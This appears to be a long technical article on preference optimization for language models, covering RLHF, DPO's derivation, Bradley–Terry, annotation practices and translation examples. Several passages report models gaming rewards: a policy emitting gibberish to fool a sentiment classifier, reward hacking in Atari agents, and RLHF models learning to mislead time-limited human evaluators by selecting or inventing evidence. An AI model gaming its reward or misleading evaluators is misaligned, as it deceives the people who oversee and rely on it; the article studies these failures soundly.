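# Preference optimization: training language models on pairwise human feedback, and its use in translation and other text generation

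## What the training starts from and what it aims at

Preference optimization fine-tunes a language model on comparisons. A judge looks at two outputs for the same prompt and marks the better one. Training on many such judgments makes the model more likely to produce outputs like the preferred ones. Developers apply it after pre-training, in which the model learns language from very large amounts of text. The best-known form is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), introduced in 2023, is simpler. Both adjust the probabilities that the model assigns to whole responses.

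### The probability of a response

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it outputs a probability for every token in its vocabulary as the next one. To generate text, software picks a token from this distribution, appends it to the text and runs the model again. The probability of a complete response is the product of these single steps. With x for the prompt and y₁ to yₙ for the tokens of the response y:

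π(y | x) = π(y₁ | x) × π(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × π(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)

If a response has three tokens with probabilities 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, its probability is their product, 0.02. For a response of several hundred tokens, the product is too small to handle conveniently, so in practice people use logarithms, which turn the product into a sum. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (Xiao and Zhu, 2026) gives both forms. In the example, the sum is −0.69 − 0.92 − 2.30 = −3.91. Each further token adds zero or a negative number, so long responses tend to have lower log-probabilities than short ones, whatever their quality.

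The symbol π stands for the policy, a reinforcement learning term. Here the policy is the language model being trained, treated as a probability distribution over responses to a prompt.

### Supervised fine-tuning and its limits

A model fresh from pre-training continues text. If a user pastes in an article and asks for a summary, such a model will probably write more of the article, as Xiao and Zhu point out. The usual remedy is supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Annotators or existing datasets supply prompts with a desired response to each, and training raises the log-probability of those responses. The tokens of the prompt do not count towards the loss, which for a single example is

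L_SFT = −log π(y | x)

SFT works well where good examples are plentiful, but *Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Xu, Sharaf and colleagues, 2024) describes two shortcomings of SFT in machine translation.

The trained model imitates its examples, so even a perfect imitation of human reference translations would reproduce their flaws, including omissions. Xu and colleagues compared the reference translations in FLORES-200, a well-regarded set of human translations, with the output of GPT-4 and of ALMA-13B-LoRA, a translation model with 13 billion parameters. They covered ten translation directions with 2,009 sentences each and used two automatic metrics that need only the source sentence and the translation. For translation into English, KIWI-XXL scored GPT-4 above the human reference in 79% of sentences and ALMA in 73%. With XCOMET, the shares were 54% and 60%. For translation out of English,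 the references had a higher average score than both systems on both metrics. No human translators judged these comparisons, so the exact shares should be treated with some caution.

The other shortcoming of SFT is that it never shows the model what to avoid. Because probabilities sum to one, raising the probability of one response lowers the total probability of the rest, but the data doesn't mark which of those are bad mistakes. A translation that drops a clause shares most of its tokens with the complete translation, so its probability may well rise too. Xu and colleagues say that strong translation models make this kind of error, and argue that fine-tuning on better references would improve the output without teaching the model to reject translations that are almost right.

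Some qualities are also hard to capture in examples. Xiao and Zhu mention tone and style, which people recognize easily but struggle to define.

### Preference pairs

A preference pair consists of a prompt x, a preferred response y_w (w for "winner"), and a dispreferred response y_l (l for "loser"). The labels are relative, so both responses may be good. In their translation data, Xu and colleagues wanted dispreferred translations that were nearly correct, so that the model would learn to get the details right.

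Choosing between two outputs is often easier than writing a good one. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) addresses tasks where people can recognize the right behaviour but cannot demonstrate it. For example, a person who could not easily steer all the joints of a simulated robot through a backflip can still watch two short clips and say which looks more like one. About an hour of such feedback was enough to train the movement. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) likewise notes that, for text, relative judgments are often easier to collect than expert demonstrations. This advantage has limits, since a judge who cannot read the source language is no better at comparing two translations than at writing one.

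Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, first asked labelers for scores from 1 to 10 but gave this up. Competent labelers used the scale differently, many scores clustered at a few values such as 7 and 8, and labelers shifted their standards as the model changed during training. Comparisons don't need a common scale. They carry less information than good scores would, since they don't record how much better the winner was, but the team found comparisons almost as useful in tests on synthetic tasks.

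### The Bradley–Terry model

People disagree about which output is better, even when they know the task well. When members of Ziegler's team each picked the best of four texts, two of them agreed about 60% of the time, compared with 25% for random picking. A mathematical model of comparisons therefore has to use probabilities.

Most of the field uses the Bradley–Terry model. It assumes that each response has a score r(x, y), and that the difference between two scores fixes the probability that a judge prefers one response to the other:

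P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = exp r(x, y₁) / (exp r(x, y₁) + exp r(x, y₂)) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂))

Here σ is the logistic function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Two responses with equal scores each have a 50% chance of winning. If the scores differ by 1, the higher-scoring response has a 73% chance, rising to 88% for a difference of 2 and 95% for a difference of 3. Christiano and colleagues compare this to Elo ratings in chess, where the gap between two players' ratings predicts the result of a game. On the usual Elo scale, a Bradley–Terry difference of 1 is about 174 points.

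The prediction depends only on the difference between the two responses' scores. Adding 10 to both leaves it unchanged, so a score of 4 means nothing by itself. Ziegler and colleagues rescaled their scores to have mean 0 and variance 1 over the original model's outputs, simply to keep them comparable across training runs.

The model simplifies how people judge. Because it gives each response a single score, it cannot represent circular preferences, in which judges favour A over B, B over C and C over A. If half the judges like brevity and half like detail, the model treats their disagreement as noise around one shared score. It also implies that judges almost never make mistakes when the gap between two scores is large enough, whereas people misread and misclick at a fairly steady rate. Christiano and colleagues corrected for this by assuming that a judge answers at random 10% of the time,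 which caps the predicted probability at 95%.

### The objective

With a score in hand, which from here on goes by the name of reward, the obvious plan is to train the policy to earn as much of it as possible. The standard objective subtracts a penalty:

maximize E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The training aims for high reward while keeping the policy close to the model it started from. The first term is the average reward over prompts from a dataset and responses that the policy itself generates. The second term penalizes the policy for moving away from the reference model π_ref, a frozen copy of the model, usually from before preference training. The KL divergence measures how far the policy has moved. It is the average of log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) over the policy's own responses, and it is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities. The setting β (beta) controls the strength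 of the penalty.

Under the same objective, each response has the value r(x, y) − β log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)). If β is 0.1 and the policy has made a response 100 times more probable than it was under the reference model, the amount subtracted from the reward is 0.1 × log 100, or 0.46. The change improves the objective only if the response's reward exceeds that of the alternatives by that much. Ziegler and colleagues set β to 0.1 and 0.03 for their two summarization datasets.

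Leaving out the second term, the penalty, can ruin the model. Ziegler and colleagues showed this by training a policy to continue passages from novels. They used a reward whose workings they knew, a classifier trained on product reviews to rate how positive a text sounded. Without the penalty, the policy continued every passage in their printed samples with the same string of gibberish, which ended in "easily easily easily!". The classifier rated the output as 99.97% positive on average. Adding a bonus for varied output produced more varied gibberish. The classifier's scores were unreliable for text unlike the reviews it was trained on, and the policy had learned to produce such text.

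The KL term mainly keeps the policy in the region where the reward is still informative. It also preserves some diversity, since a policy trained on reward alone could end up giving one high-scoring answer per prompt, a failure that Rafailov and colleagues call mode collapse. In the experiments with novels, the labelers judged only style, and the KL term kept the text coherent and on topic by keeping the policy close to the original model.

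The penalty does not correct a reward that is wrong for ordinary, fluent text. In the same work, Ziegler and colleagues trained summarizers on 60,000 human labels, with the KL term in place. The resulting models mostly copied, which the labelers rewarded but was some way from what the researchers had wanted. The models took 71% of their summary sentences whole from the source for Reddit posts and 98% for news articles. Labelers preferred these summaries to human-written ones in 96% and 84% of cases. They also preferred, by a smaller margin, a baseline that just copied the first three sentences. Their instructions told them to penalize inaccuracy and did not mention copying. The researchers suspect that some labelers checked for copied sentences as a quick test of accuracy.

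### The three stages of RLHF

RLHF is the original route to this objective. In the form that Rafailov and colleagues summarize, it has three stages.

1. Supervised fine-tuning. Developers fine-tune a pre-trained model on good examples of the task. The result is the starting point for the policy, and a frozen copy of it becomes the reference model.
2. Reward modelling. The fine-tuned model generates two responses to each prompt and people mark the one they prefer. A separate network, the reward model, then learns to score responses so that the Bradley–Terry formula predicts these choices. It is usually a copy of the language model with a new final layer that outputs a single number. For each pair its loss is −log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)). This comes to 0.31 when the preferred response scores 1 point higher and to 1.31 when it scores 1 point lower.
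3. Reinforcement learning. The policy generates responses, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm, typically Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), adjusts the policy to raise the reward minus the KL penalty.

The third stage uses reinforcement learning because the policy's output is a string of discrete choices, so the reward cannot be differentiated back through the text. The algorithm has to work from sampled responses and their scores, and a score normally arrives only once the response is complete. This stage takes a lot of computation because it keeps several large models in use at once and constantly generates new text. DPO pursues the same objective with one loss computed directly on the preference pairs, so it needs neither a separate reward model nor reinforcement learning.

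### Origins

The statistics are much older than language models. Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published their model of paired comparisons in 1952, and Ernst Zermelo had studied the same formula in the 1920s. By 2009 at the latest, researchers were using human feedback in reinforcement learning on small problems.

Christiano and colleagues, at OpenAI and DeepMind, applied the idea to deep neural networks in 2017. Contractors watched pairs of one- to two-second clips from Atari games and simulated robots, and took three to five seconds over each choice. They gave feedback on less than 1% of what the agent did, which took between 30 minutes and 5 hours of human time per task. *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (Ibarz, Leike and colleagues, 2018) added expert demonstrations to the comparisons. The resulting agents beat plain imitation in seven of nine games,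 but the paper also reports cases of reward hacking, where an agent scores highly on the learned reward without doing what people wanted.

Kreutzer and colleagues (2018) had already used human evaluations as rewards for a translation system. Ziegler and colleagues (2019), who cite that work, added a large pre-trained model, a 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2. They took the KL penalty from work by Jaques and colleagues (2017 and 2019) on music and dialogue. Labelers picked the best of four continuations rather than the better of two. 5,000 such choices were enough for the tuned model to beat the untuned one in 88% of comparisons for cheerful text and 86% for vivid description. OpenAI used the same basic method in 2022 for InstructGPT, the predecessor of ChatGPT, and it then became widely popular.

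## Collecting the comparisons

Before preference training starts, developers need prompts, at least two responses to each, and a judge to choose between them. They also decide what form the judge's answer takes and which pairs to keep. These choices matter because the model learns what counts as "better" only from the resulting comparisons.

### Who judges

Many projects pay people to compare outputs, with some hiring crowdworkers through online platforms and others hiring experts in the subject. Experts cost more, but they can check claims that a crowdworker has to take on trust. MultiPref, a public preference dataset, contains judgments from both groups. *Whose Gold?* (2026) used it to rank the same models by each group's labels and got the same order, although the groups often disagreed on individual pairs. Reward models learn from individual pairs, so the choice of annotators can affect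 training even when it doesn't change how models rank.

Users supply judgments too. On Chatbot Arena, a public website, people enter their own prompts, see answers from two models and vote for the better one. *Offline Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback in Real-World Sequence-to-Sequence Tasks* (2020) points out that users of an ordinary product normally see and rate only one output. Such ratings can be too noisy to learn from. In *Reliability and Learnability of Human Bandit Feedback for Sequence-to-Sequence Reinforcement Learning*, Kreutzer, Uyheng and Riezler (2018) describe a failed attempt to improve an online shop's translation system with 148,000 star ratings from users, covering about 70,000 product titles. The researchers attributed the failure to unreliable ratings.

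Language models now do much of the judging. For Tülu 3, an openly documented model, GPT-4o scored responses to 271,000 prompts. Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025), in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, put the cost at about $10,000, or roughly four cents per prompt. LLM judges also have biases. Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, list length, formatting, and similarity between the judge and the model that wrote the response. Different LLM judges may still produce nearly the same data. *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (2026) used four LLM judges. When labels from different judges went through the same procedure, 91.7% of pairs kept the same preferred response and only 1.2% reversed. This shows that the judges were consistent, but judges with the same bias would also agree.

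Software can also provide labels by running code against tests, comparing a mathematical answer with the known one, or scoring translations with an automatic metric. Tests and known answers add little noise to the labels but exist only for some tasks.

### What the judge records

The simplest feedback a judge can give is a choice between two responses. Judges can also rank several responses, and a ranking of four yields six pairs. They can also give each response a score, rate separate qualities such as accuracy and style, write comments, or correct the text.

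*Large Language Model Alignment with Complex Feedback* (2026), a survey that has not been peer reviewed, analysed HelpSteer3, a dataset with preferences, scores and written comments. The preferences alone held most of the information needed to recover the annotators' combined preference. That result follows partly from the choice of target, which was itself a preference. The comments helped explain how strong a preference was and why annotators disagreed.

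Ziegler and colleagues switched from scores to comparisons, and Kreutzer and colleagues tested the two formats against each other. They took 400 German sentences from TED talks and had two systems translate each into English. Sixteen raters scored the 800 translations from 1 to 5, and 14 compared them in pairs, with "no preference" as an option. The researchers showed some items twice to check each rater's consistency. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's α, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. They then trained a reward model on each kind of feedback and used each model to improve a translation system.

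| | Five-point ratings | Pairwise choices |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement between raters (α) | 0.23, or 0.28 after standardizing | 0.24 |
| Raters' agreement with themselves (α) | 0.40 | 0.51 |
| Reward model's rank correlation with translation error (more negative is better) | −0.22 | −0.13 |
| BLEU after training, from 27.0 before (overlap with reference translations, higher is better) | 28.1 | 27.8 |

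Standardizing means subtracting each rater's average and dividing by the spread of that rater's scores, which removes habits such as marking everything generously. With that correction, ratings were at least as reliable as pairwise choices, and the models learned more from them. Raters were more consistent with themselves in the pairwise task, but the difference was not statistically significant. Dropping the less consistent raters raised agreement on the ratings to 0.51, but the translation system stayed at 28.1 BLEU.

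The experiment was small and used much smaller networks than today's, and the final gap was 0.3 BLEU. It still weakens the claim that comparisons are always the more reliable format. Standardizing also requires a fair number of ratings from each person, which a project with many occasional annotators may not have.

A compromise is to ask people which output they prefer and by how much. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), participants indicated which of two answers they would rather receive on a scale from "A much better" through "about the same" to "B much better". The researchers removed 151 of 972 judgments because of incomplete pairs, failed attention checks or other odd behaviour.

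### How often judges agree

Agreement rates understate the accuracy of individual labels. If a judge picks the truly preferred response 80% of the time, two independent judgments of the same pair will match in only 68% of cases (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2).

People do not always make the same choice when they repeat a comparison. Ten participants in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* repeated comparisons after three days and favoured the same response in 68.0% of 75 cases. The rate was 73.9% when they had first answered "much better" and 58.6% when they had first answered "slightly better", so the researchers tested their models only on the "much better" pairs.

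For *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), three experts judged each of 5,651 pairs of research reports. Two experts agreed 71.4% of the time, and all three agreed on 57.8% of pairs. Agreement varied with the subject. Corrected for chance, it was 0.503 for law and 0.348 for the arts. The paper treats 71.4% as a practical upper limit for a model trained on these labels. That limit seems too low if each label is a majority vote, because a majority vote is more reliable than one expert's judgment. If three independent judges are each right 80% of the time, their majority vote is right about 90% of the time.

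*Whose Gold?* reports that two experts judging the same item in MultiPref disagreed 50.1% of the time. The dataset allows ties, so annotators can disagree in more ways than they could with a forced choice. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) looked at HelpSteer2, which has 12,000 pairs with three to five annotators each. In 24% of the pairs, annotators disagreed about which response was better and at least one had more than a slight preference.

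Voting corrects slips, but it hides real differences in taste. If two of three people prefer the shorter answer, the majority label is the same as if all three did. Kreutzer and colleagues kept the split. With q for the share of raters who preferred the first response and P for the Bradley–Terry probability that it wins, the reward model's loss for a pair is

L = −[q log P + (1 − q) log(1 − P)]

If q is 0.75, the loss is lowest when P is also 0.75, which corresponds to a score difference of 1.10. If the record shows only that the first response won, q is 1 and the loss keeps falling as the difference grows, so that pair alone sets no limit on the difference.

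### Ties

The Bradley–Terry model gives no probability to a tie, so developers usually discard tied pairs. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2024) cite two examples in *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties*: Meta's Llama 3 team dropped pairs with similar responses before DPO, and Alibaba's Qwen2 team had a reward model choose the best and worst of several responses.

Chen and colleagues tested the effect of keeping tied pairs in the training data. For Chinese–English translation, they sampled 32 translations per sentence and scored them with a metric that compares each to a reference translation. The best and worst formed a clear pair, and the two closest in score formed a tied pair. This gave about 16,000 of each. They built a smaller French–English set the same way. For summarization, the tied pair was the one that a first DPO model separated least. On all three tasks,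 adding tied pairs to ordinary DPO made the results worse and kept the trained models closer to the reference model.

The team then replaced Bradley–Terry with two older models that allow ties. The one by Rao and Kupper, from 1967, assumes that a judge cannot perceive differences below some threshold α. The probability that the first response wins becomes

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ(d − α)

where d is the score difference. Chen and colleagues set α to 1.10, so two equal responses tie half the time. At a difference of 2, the better response wins in 71% of comparisons, ties in 25% and loses in 4%. Bradley–Terry gives 88% wins and 12% losses. The other model, by Davidson (1970), makes the probability of a tie proportional to the geometric mean of the two win probabilities.

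With either model, training pushes apart the scores of the two outputs in a clear pair and pulls together those in a tied pair. Both variants roughly matched the quality of DPO trained on clear pairs alone, with a smaller KL divergence from the reference model. They also recognized ties better. At β = 0.1, the Rao–Kupper variant identified 72% of unseen tied translation pairs, compared with 33% for DPO trained only on clear pairs.

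Discarding ties is therefore sensible for ordinary DPO, but keeping them helps when the loss is designed to handle them. The experiment used ties constructed from automatic scores, so it doesn't show whether pairs that people judge "about the same" would work as well.

### Which pairs teach most

Human-labelled sets often hold thousands or tens of thousands of pairs, and machine-labelled sets can hold hundreds of thousands. Adding more pairs does not always improve the model. The developers of Olmo 3, an open model family, treated the size of the dataset as a setting to tune, because stopping training early affected the result.

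The quality gap within a pair matters too. Xu and colleagues wanted dispreferred translations that were nearly correct, which makes the gap narrow, while the Qwen2 team paired the best response with the worst, which makes it wide. Geng and colleagues' "delta learning" hypothesis is that a model can learn from the difference between two responses even if both are worse than what it already produces.

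The first experiment used a feature that is easy to count, the number of bold section headings in an answer. A Llama model with 3 billion parameters used 5.9 on average. Supervised fine-tuning on answers with three headings reduced this to 4.4. DPO on pairs in which an answer with three headings was preferred to one with two raised it to 81.1, and the model turned nearly every word into a heading. Reversing the preference lowered the average to 1.1, and pairs with equal numbers of headings left it almost unchanged. DPO had moved the model in the direction of the difference between the paired answers, far beyond the numbers of headings in the examples.

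The effect also appeared in tests of general ability. Geng and colleagues took UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset, and removed all responses from models about as strong as the 3-billion-parameter Llama or stronger. Fine-tuning the Llama model on the remaining preferred responses lowered its average score over eight benchmarks from 57.8 to 54.0, while DPO on the same pairs raised it to 59.0.

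They then applied the idea to Tülu 3. A 3-billion-parameter Qwen model wrote every preferred response and a 1.5-billion-parameter one wrote every dispreferred response, with no judge comparing them. Training on these pairs raised the starting model's average score over 11 benchmarks from 57.2 to 63.4, compared with 63.0 for the original GPT-4o-labelled data. When GPT-4o labelled the new pairs, it preferred the larger model's response 80.5% of the time.

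The team tested how far apart in quality the two responses in a pair should be by trying all 21 pairings of seven Qwen models. GPT-4o rated the responses from 1 to 5. Results improved until the average gap reached about 0.55 points and then levelled off. Gains were smaller when the preferred responses were far below the trained model's own level. Two datasets made the trained model worse. In these, the preferred responses came from a 72-billion-parameter model and the rejected ones from a 32- or 14-billion-parameter model. Both responses in these pairs were much better than what the trained model could write, and training lowered the probability of both. The researchers suspect that this taught the model to avoid good behaviour.

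Geng and colleagues also proved a version of the effect for logistic regression, a simple classifier. Two weak teachers each push the student partly towards the right answer and partly in a wrong direction. Subtracting the worse teacher's push from the better one's leaves a net push towards the right answer. With many dimensions, the remaining errors are mostly unrelated to the student's own, so they do little harm if training stops early enough.

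*Olmo 3* (2025) describes the method at a larger scale. Further fine-tuning on answers from Qwen3 32B had made the reasoning model worse. The developers paired those answers with ones from the much weaker Qwen3 0.6B, for 200,000 prompts, and ran DPO. The 7-billion-parameter model rose from 69.6% to 74.6% on the 2024 AIME mathematics competition and from 67.8% to 75.1% on a coding benchmark. It fell by two points on MATH, an older mathematics benchmark, and on a test of following instructions. Since Qwen3 32B is a strong model, these results are better evidence for pairing answers that differ widely in quality than for using weak data.

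Curci and colleagues found in October 2026 that preference data can lose its benefit when the responses come from only two models. They took a dataset built from many models' responses and an LLM judge, and regenerated the responses with one larger and one smaller model. The original data improved a 1-billion-parameter Olmo model by 4.8 points on average, while the two-model versions, averaged over several pairings, lowered its score by 0.1 points. Other models they trained showed the same pattern.

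Their explanation is that two models differ in style as well as quality. Suppose the larger model uses bullet points in a share p₁ of its answers and the smaller in a share p₂. Someone who looks only at bullet points can then guess the preferred answer with accuracy

½ + ½ |p₁ − p₂|

With shares of 80% and 30%, that is 75%. More data doesn't help, because each new pair has the same bias. The policy can lower its loss by copying the style, much as the Llama model did with headings. Adding more models to the pool, even without a judge, partly solved the problem for most of the models tested. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reports a related danger, in which a habit of agreeing with the user spreads through pairs on neutral subjects.

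It is unclear why the two-model method worked for Geng and colleagues but not here. Model size alone doesn't explain the difference, since both teams trained models with 7 and 8 billion parameters. Until the reason is known, it is safer to draw responses from several models and to check whether a simple classifier can predict the labels from style.

### What human judges miss

Judges' preferences can only reflect what they notice in the outputs. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, asked one group of crowdworkers to rate outputs for overall quality and another to mark ten kinds of error in them. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the overall rating most, while factual errors and misrepresentations of the source text lowered it much less. The second group agreed more about refusals, which are obvious, than about factual errors, which take work to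 check (0.94 versus 0.64, where 1 is perfect agreement).

In a second experiment, hidden instructions made the models write either authoritatively or cautiously, and the researchers checked some of the outputs for errors themselves. Crowdworkers missed factual errors, especially in assertive text. They reported more factual errors in cautious answers than in ordinary ones, although the researchers had found fewer. Ratings of assertiveness and overall quality had a correlation of 0.68. The correlation alone doesn't prove bias, because good answers may deserve a confident tone. The error counts are stronger evidence, although the researchers' own checks are not a neutral standard.

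Training can exploit this weakness. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained one model to answer questions about long passages and argue for its answers, and another to write programs. Human evaluators had three minutes per answer and ten per program. With a reward model trained on Chatbot Arena votes, RLHF raised the share of answers that evaluators accepted by 9.4 percentage points, while the share of correct answers barely changed. On questions the model got wrong both before and after training, evaluators accepted 46.7% of the earlier answers and 70.2% of the later ones. The model had learned to select or invent supporting evidence.

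The share of programs that evaluators accepted rose by 14.3 points, again with little gain in correctness. For this task, the model was rewarded when a program passed the two simplest tests. This rule was chosen to imitate evaluators, who wrote 2.4 simple tests on average. Such a narrow reward is easy to exploit, so the result for answers is better evidence about ordinary preference training. Evaluators had limited time in both tasks, and people with more time would probably catch more errors.

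Agreement between judges does not protect against this, because a confident tone can mislead all of them in the same way. Wen and colleagues also tried a detector that uses a model's internal activity. It had worked almost perfectly on deliberately sabotaged models but did no better than chance on theirs. Hosking and colleagues recommend using trained, motivated annotators, carefully combining several judgments per item, and directly measuring the qualities that matter. The legal dataset described above takes the last approach. Judges label correctness, completeness and faithfulness to the sources separately, and a fixed procedure turns those labels into a preference. When software can test an answer, developers can use it instead of judges to check correctness.

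### One pair, from prompt to record

In the study by Kreutzer and colleagues, raters see a German sentence and two translations, without a reference translation, and choose the better translation or "no preference". In one example from a TED talk, the speaker says she also works as a "PatientInnenanwältin", an advocate for patients, and jokes that she is an impatient one. One translation has "a patient woman" for the job, and the other has "the patient's lawyer", which is clumsy but keeps the meaning.

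Suppose that nine of the 14 raters choose the second translation, three choose the first and two have no preference. (These votes are invented for the example.) Leaving out the undecided, the second translation wins 9 of 12 votes. A full record would look like this:

| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Prompt | "Der andere Hut, den ich bei meiner Arbeit getragen habe …" |
| Preferred response | "… is the activist, the patient's lawyer …" |
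| Dispreferred response | "… is the activist, as a patient woman …" |
| Votes | 9 for, 3 against, 2 no preference |
| Share of decided votes | 0.75 |
| Origin | the system behind each translation, and the raters' IDs |

DPO in its original form uses only the first three fields. It treats this pair exactly like one on which all 14 raters agreed.

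## From comparisons to a loss: Direct Preference Optimization step by step

DPO trains on a record like this one by minimizing a number computed from the prompt and the two translations. Rafailov and colleagues derived the formula for that number from the RLHF objective. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* lists Zephyr-β, Llama 3 Instruct and Tülu 3 among the models trained with DPO or a variant since its release in May 2023.

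### The derivation

The derivation starts with an unmeasured reward r(x, y) and gives a formula for the optimal policy in terms of that reward. Rearranging the formula expresses the reward in terms of the policy.

1. Find the best policy for a given reward. For one prompt, the objective is the average of r(x, y) − β log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) over the policy's own responses. Dividing by −β turns the maximization into a minimization. Because r/β equals log exp(r/β), the two terms then combine into one logarithm, whose average should be as small as possible:

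   log [ π(y | x) / (π_ref(y | x) exp(r(x, y)/β)) ]

   The values of the denominator don't sum to 1 over all responses, so they are not yet probabilities. Call their sum Z(x). Dividing by it gives a proper distribution:

   π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

The quantity to minimize is now KL(π ‖ π*) − log Z(x). Z(x) does not depend on the policy, so we only need to minimize the KL divergence. The divergence is never negative and equals zero only when the two distributions are identical, so the best policy is π*. This policy multiplies each of the reference model's probabilities by a factor that grows exponentially with the reward, then rescales them to sum to 1.

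2. Solve for the reward. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

   r(x, y) = β log(π*(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) + β log Z(x)

The first term measures how much more probable a response is under the best policy than under the reference model. The second term is the same for every response to the prompt.

3. Substitute this into the Bradley–Terry model, which needs only the difference between two rewards:

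   r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l) = [β log(π*(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_w | x)) + β log Z(x)] − [β log(π*(y_l | x) / π_ref(y_l | x)) + β log Z(x)]

4. Cancel the normalizing term. β log Z(x) appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so it drops out. This makes the method practical, because Z(x) is a sum over every possible response. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷⁰ responses of exactly 100 tokens.

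5. Write the loss. The best policy is unknown, so the policy in training takes its place. Training then adjusts the policy to make the judges' recorded choices as probable as possible. For a single pair, the loss is

   L_DPO = −log σ( β log(π(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_w | x)) − β log(π(y_l | x) / π_ref(y_l | x)) )

The quantity β log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) is the implicit reward of a response. The margin is the implicit reward of the preferred response minus that of the dispreferred one, and the loss is −log σ(margin). RLHF trains its reward model with the same formula, using the reward model's scores instead of implicit rewards. This explains the DPO paper's subtitle, "Your Language Model is Secretly a Reward Model".

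A small example makes the first two steps easier to check. Suppose a prompt has only three possible responses.

| Response | Reference probability | Reward | Best policy, β = 1 | Best policy, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| y₁ | 0.50 | 0 | 0.18 | below 0.0001 |
| y₂ | 0.30 | 1 | 0.29 | below 0.0001 |
| y₃ | 0.20 | 2 | 0.53 | above 0.9999 |

With β = 1, Z(x) is 2.79 and its logarithm is 1.03. The implicit rewards under the best policy are −1.03, −0.03 and 0.97. Each is 1.03 below the true reward, so the differences between responses equal the true differences. With β = 0.1 and the same rewards, the best policy puts almost all its probability on y₃.

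Dropping Z(x) does not affect the result. Rafailov and colleagues prove that if two rewards differ by an amount that depends only on the prompt, they predict the same preferences and have the same best policy. They also show that, under mild assumptions, every reward has an equivalent that can be written as an implicit reward.

The derivation also extends from pairs to rankings. The Plackett–Luce model treats a ranking as a series of choices, first the best of all the responses, then the best of those remaining, and so on. Z(x) cancels in this model too. Lambert notes that developers use the ranking version far less.

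### What a training step does

The gradient of the loss gives the direction in which changing the model's parameters would raise the loss fastest, and training moves the parameters the opposite way. With r̂ for the implicit reward, the gradient for one pair is

∇L_DPO = −β · σ(r̂(x, y_l) − r̂(x, y_w)) · [∇log π(y_w | x) − ∇log π(y_l | x)]

The term ∇log π(y_w | x) raises the probability of the preferred response, as supervised fine-tuning would, and −∇log π(y_l | x) lowers the probability of the dispreferred one. The factor σ(r̂(x, y_l) − r̂(x, y_w)) is a weight between 0 and 1 that scales both terms. It is large when the implicit rewards rank the pair wrongly. When the margin r̂(x, y_w) − r̂(x, y_l) is −2, the weight is 0.88; at 0 it is 0.5, and at 3 it is 0.05. The reference model is frozen, so it affects the gradient only through this weight.

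Rafailov and colleagues found that a simpler method without the weight can make the model's output degenerate. A log-probability has no lower limit, so an unweighted loss can keep lowering that of the dispreferred response at full strength long after the model has learned to distinguish the two responses.

The original paper gives the correct gradient in its main text, but its appendix swaps the preferred and dispreferred responses inside the weight. Implementing the appendix version would give the most weight to pairs that the model already ranks correctly. Lambert's derivation also has the right order.

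### One translation pair in numbers

This example uses the pair from the TED talk, in which judges preferred "the patient's lawyer" to "a patient woman", with β set to 0.1. The reference model gives the preferred translation a log-probability of −42 and the dispreferred one −40 (both values are invented), so it assigns the worse translation about seven times the probability of the better one.

| | Start of training | Later |
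|---|---|---|
| Policy's log-probability, preferred | −42 | −38 |
| Policy's log-probability, dispreferred | −40 | −45 |
| Implicit reward, preferred | 0 | 0.1 × (−38 + 42) = 0.4 |
| Implicit reward, dispreferred | 0 | 0.1 × (−45 + 40) = −0.5 |
| Margin | 0 | 0.9 |
| Predicted chance that the preferred one wins | 50% | 71% |
| Loss | 0.693 | 0.341 |
| Weight in the gradient | 0.5 | 0.289 |

At the start, the policy is a copy of the reference model, so both implicit rewards are zero. Every pair in the dataset has a loss of log 2, or 0.693, and a weight of 0.5. The reference model gives the worse translation a higher probability, but this doesn't affect the starting values because the loss measures only changes from the reference.

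Later in training, the preferred translation is about 55 times as probable as it was, and the dispreferred one is about 1/148 as probable. The pair still affects training, but its weight has fallen by more than 40%.

The example also shows the effect of β. The gap between the two log-probabilities has moved by 9, from −2 to 7. With β = 0.5, a shift of only 1.8 would give the same margin and loss, so with a larger β the model needs to change less to reach a given loss.

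For each pair, the loss uses only four numbers, the log-probabilities of both responses under the policy and under the reference model. Because the reference model doesn't change during training, software can compute its two log-probabilities once beforehand and store them.

In the original method, both responses come from the reference model. Developers who reuse a public dataset often don't have the model that generated its responses. In that case, Rafailov and colleagues first fine-tune a model on the preferred responses and then use it as the reference model.

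### What the derivation assumes

DPO and RLHF lead to the same policy only under certain conditions. Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024) name two in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*: the Bradley–Terry model must fit the preferences perfectly, and RLHF must find the reward that minimizes its loss. The first step of the derivation also searches over all possible probability distributions, but a real network can represent only some of them. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025) studies the resulting errors.

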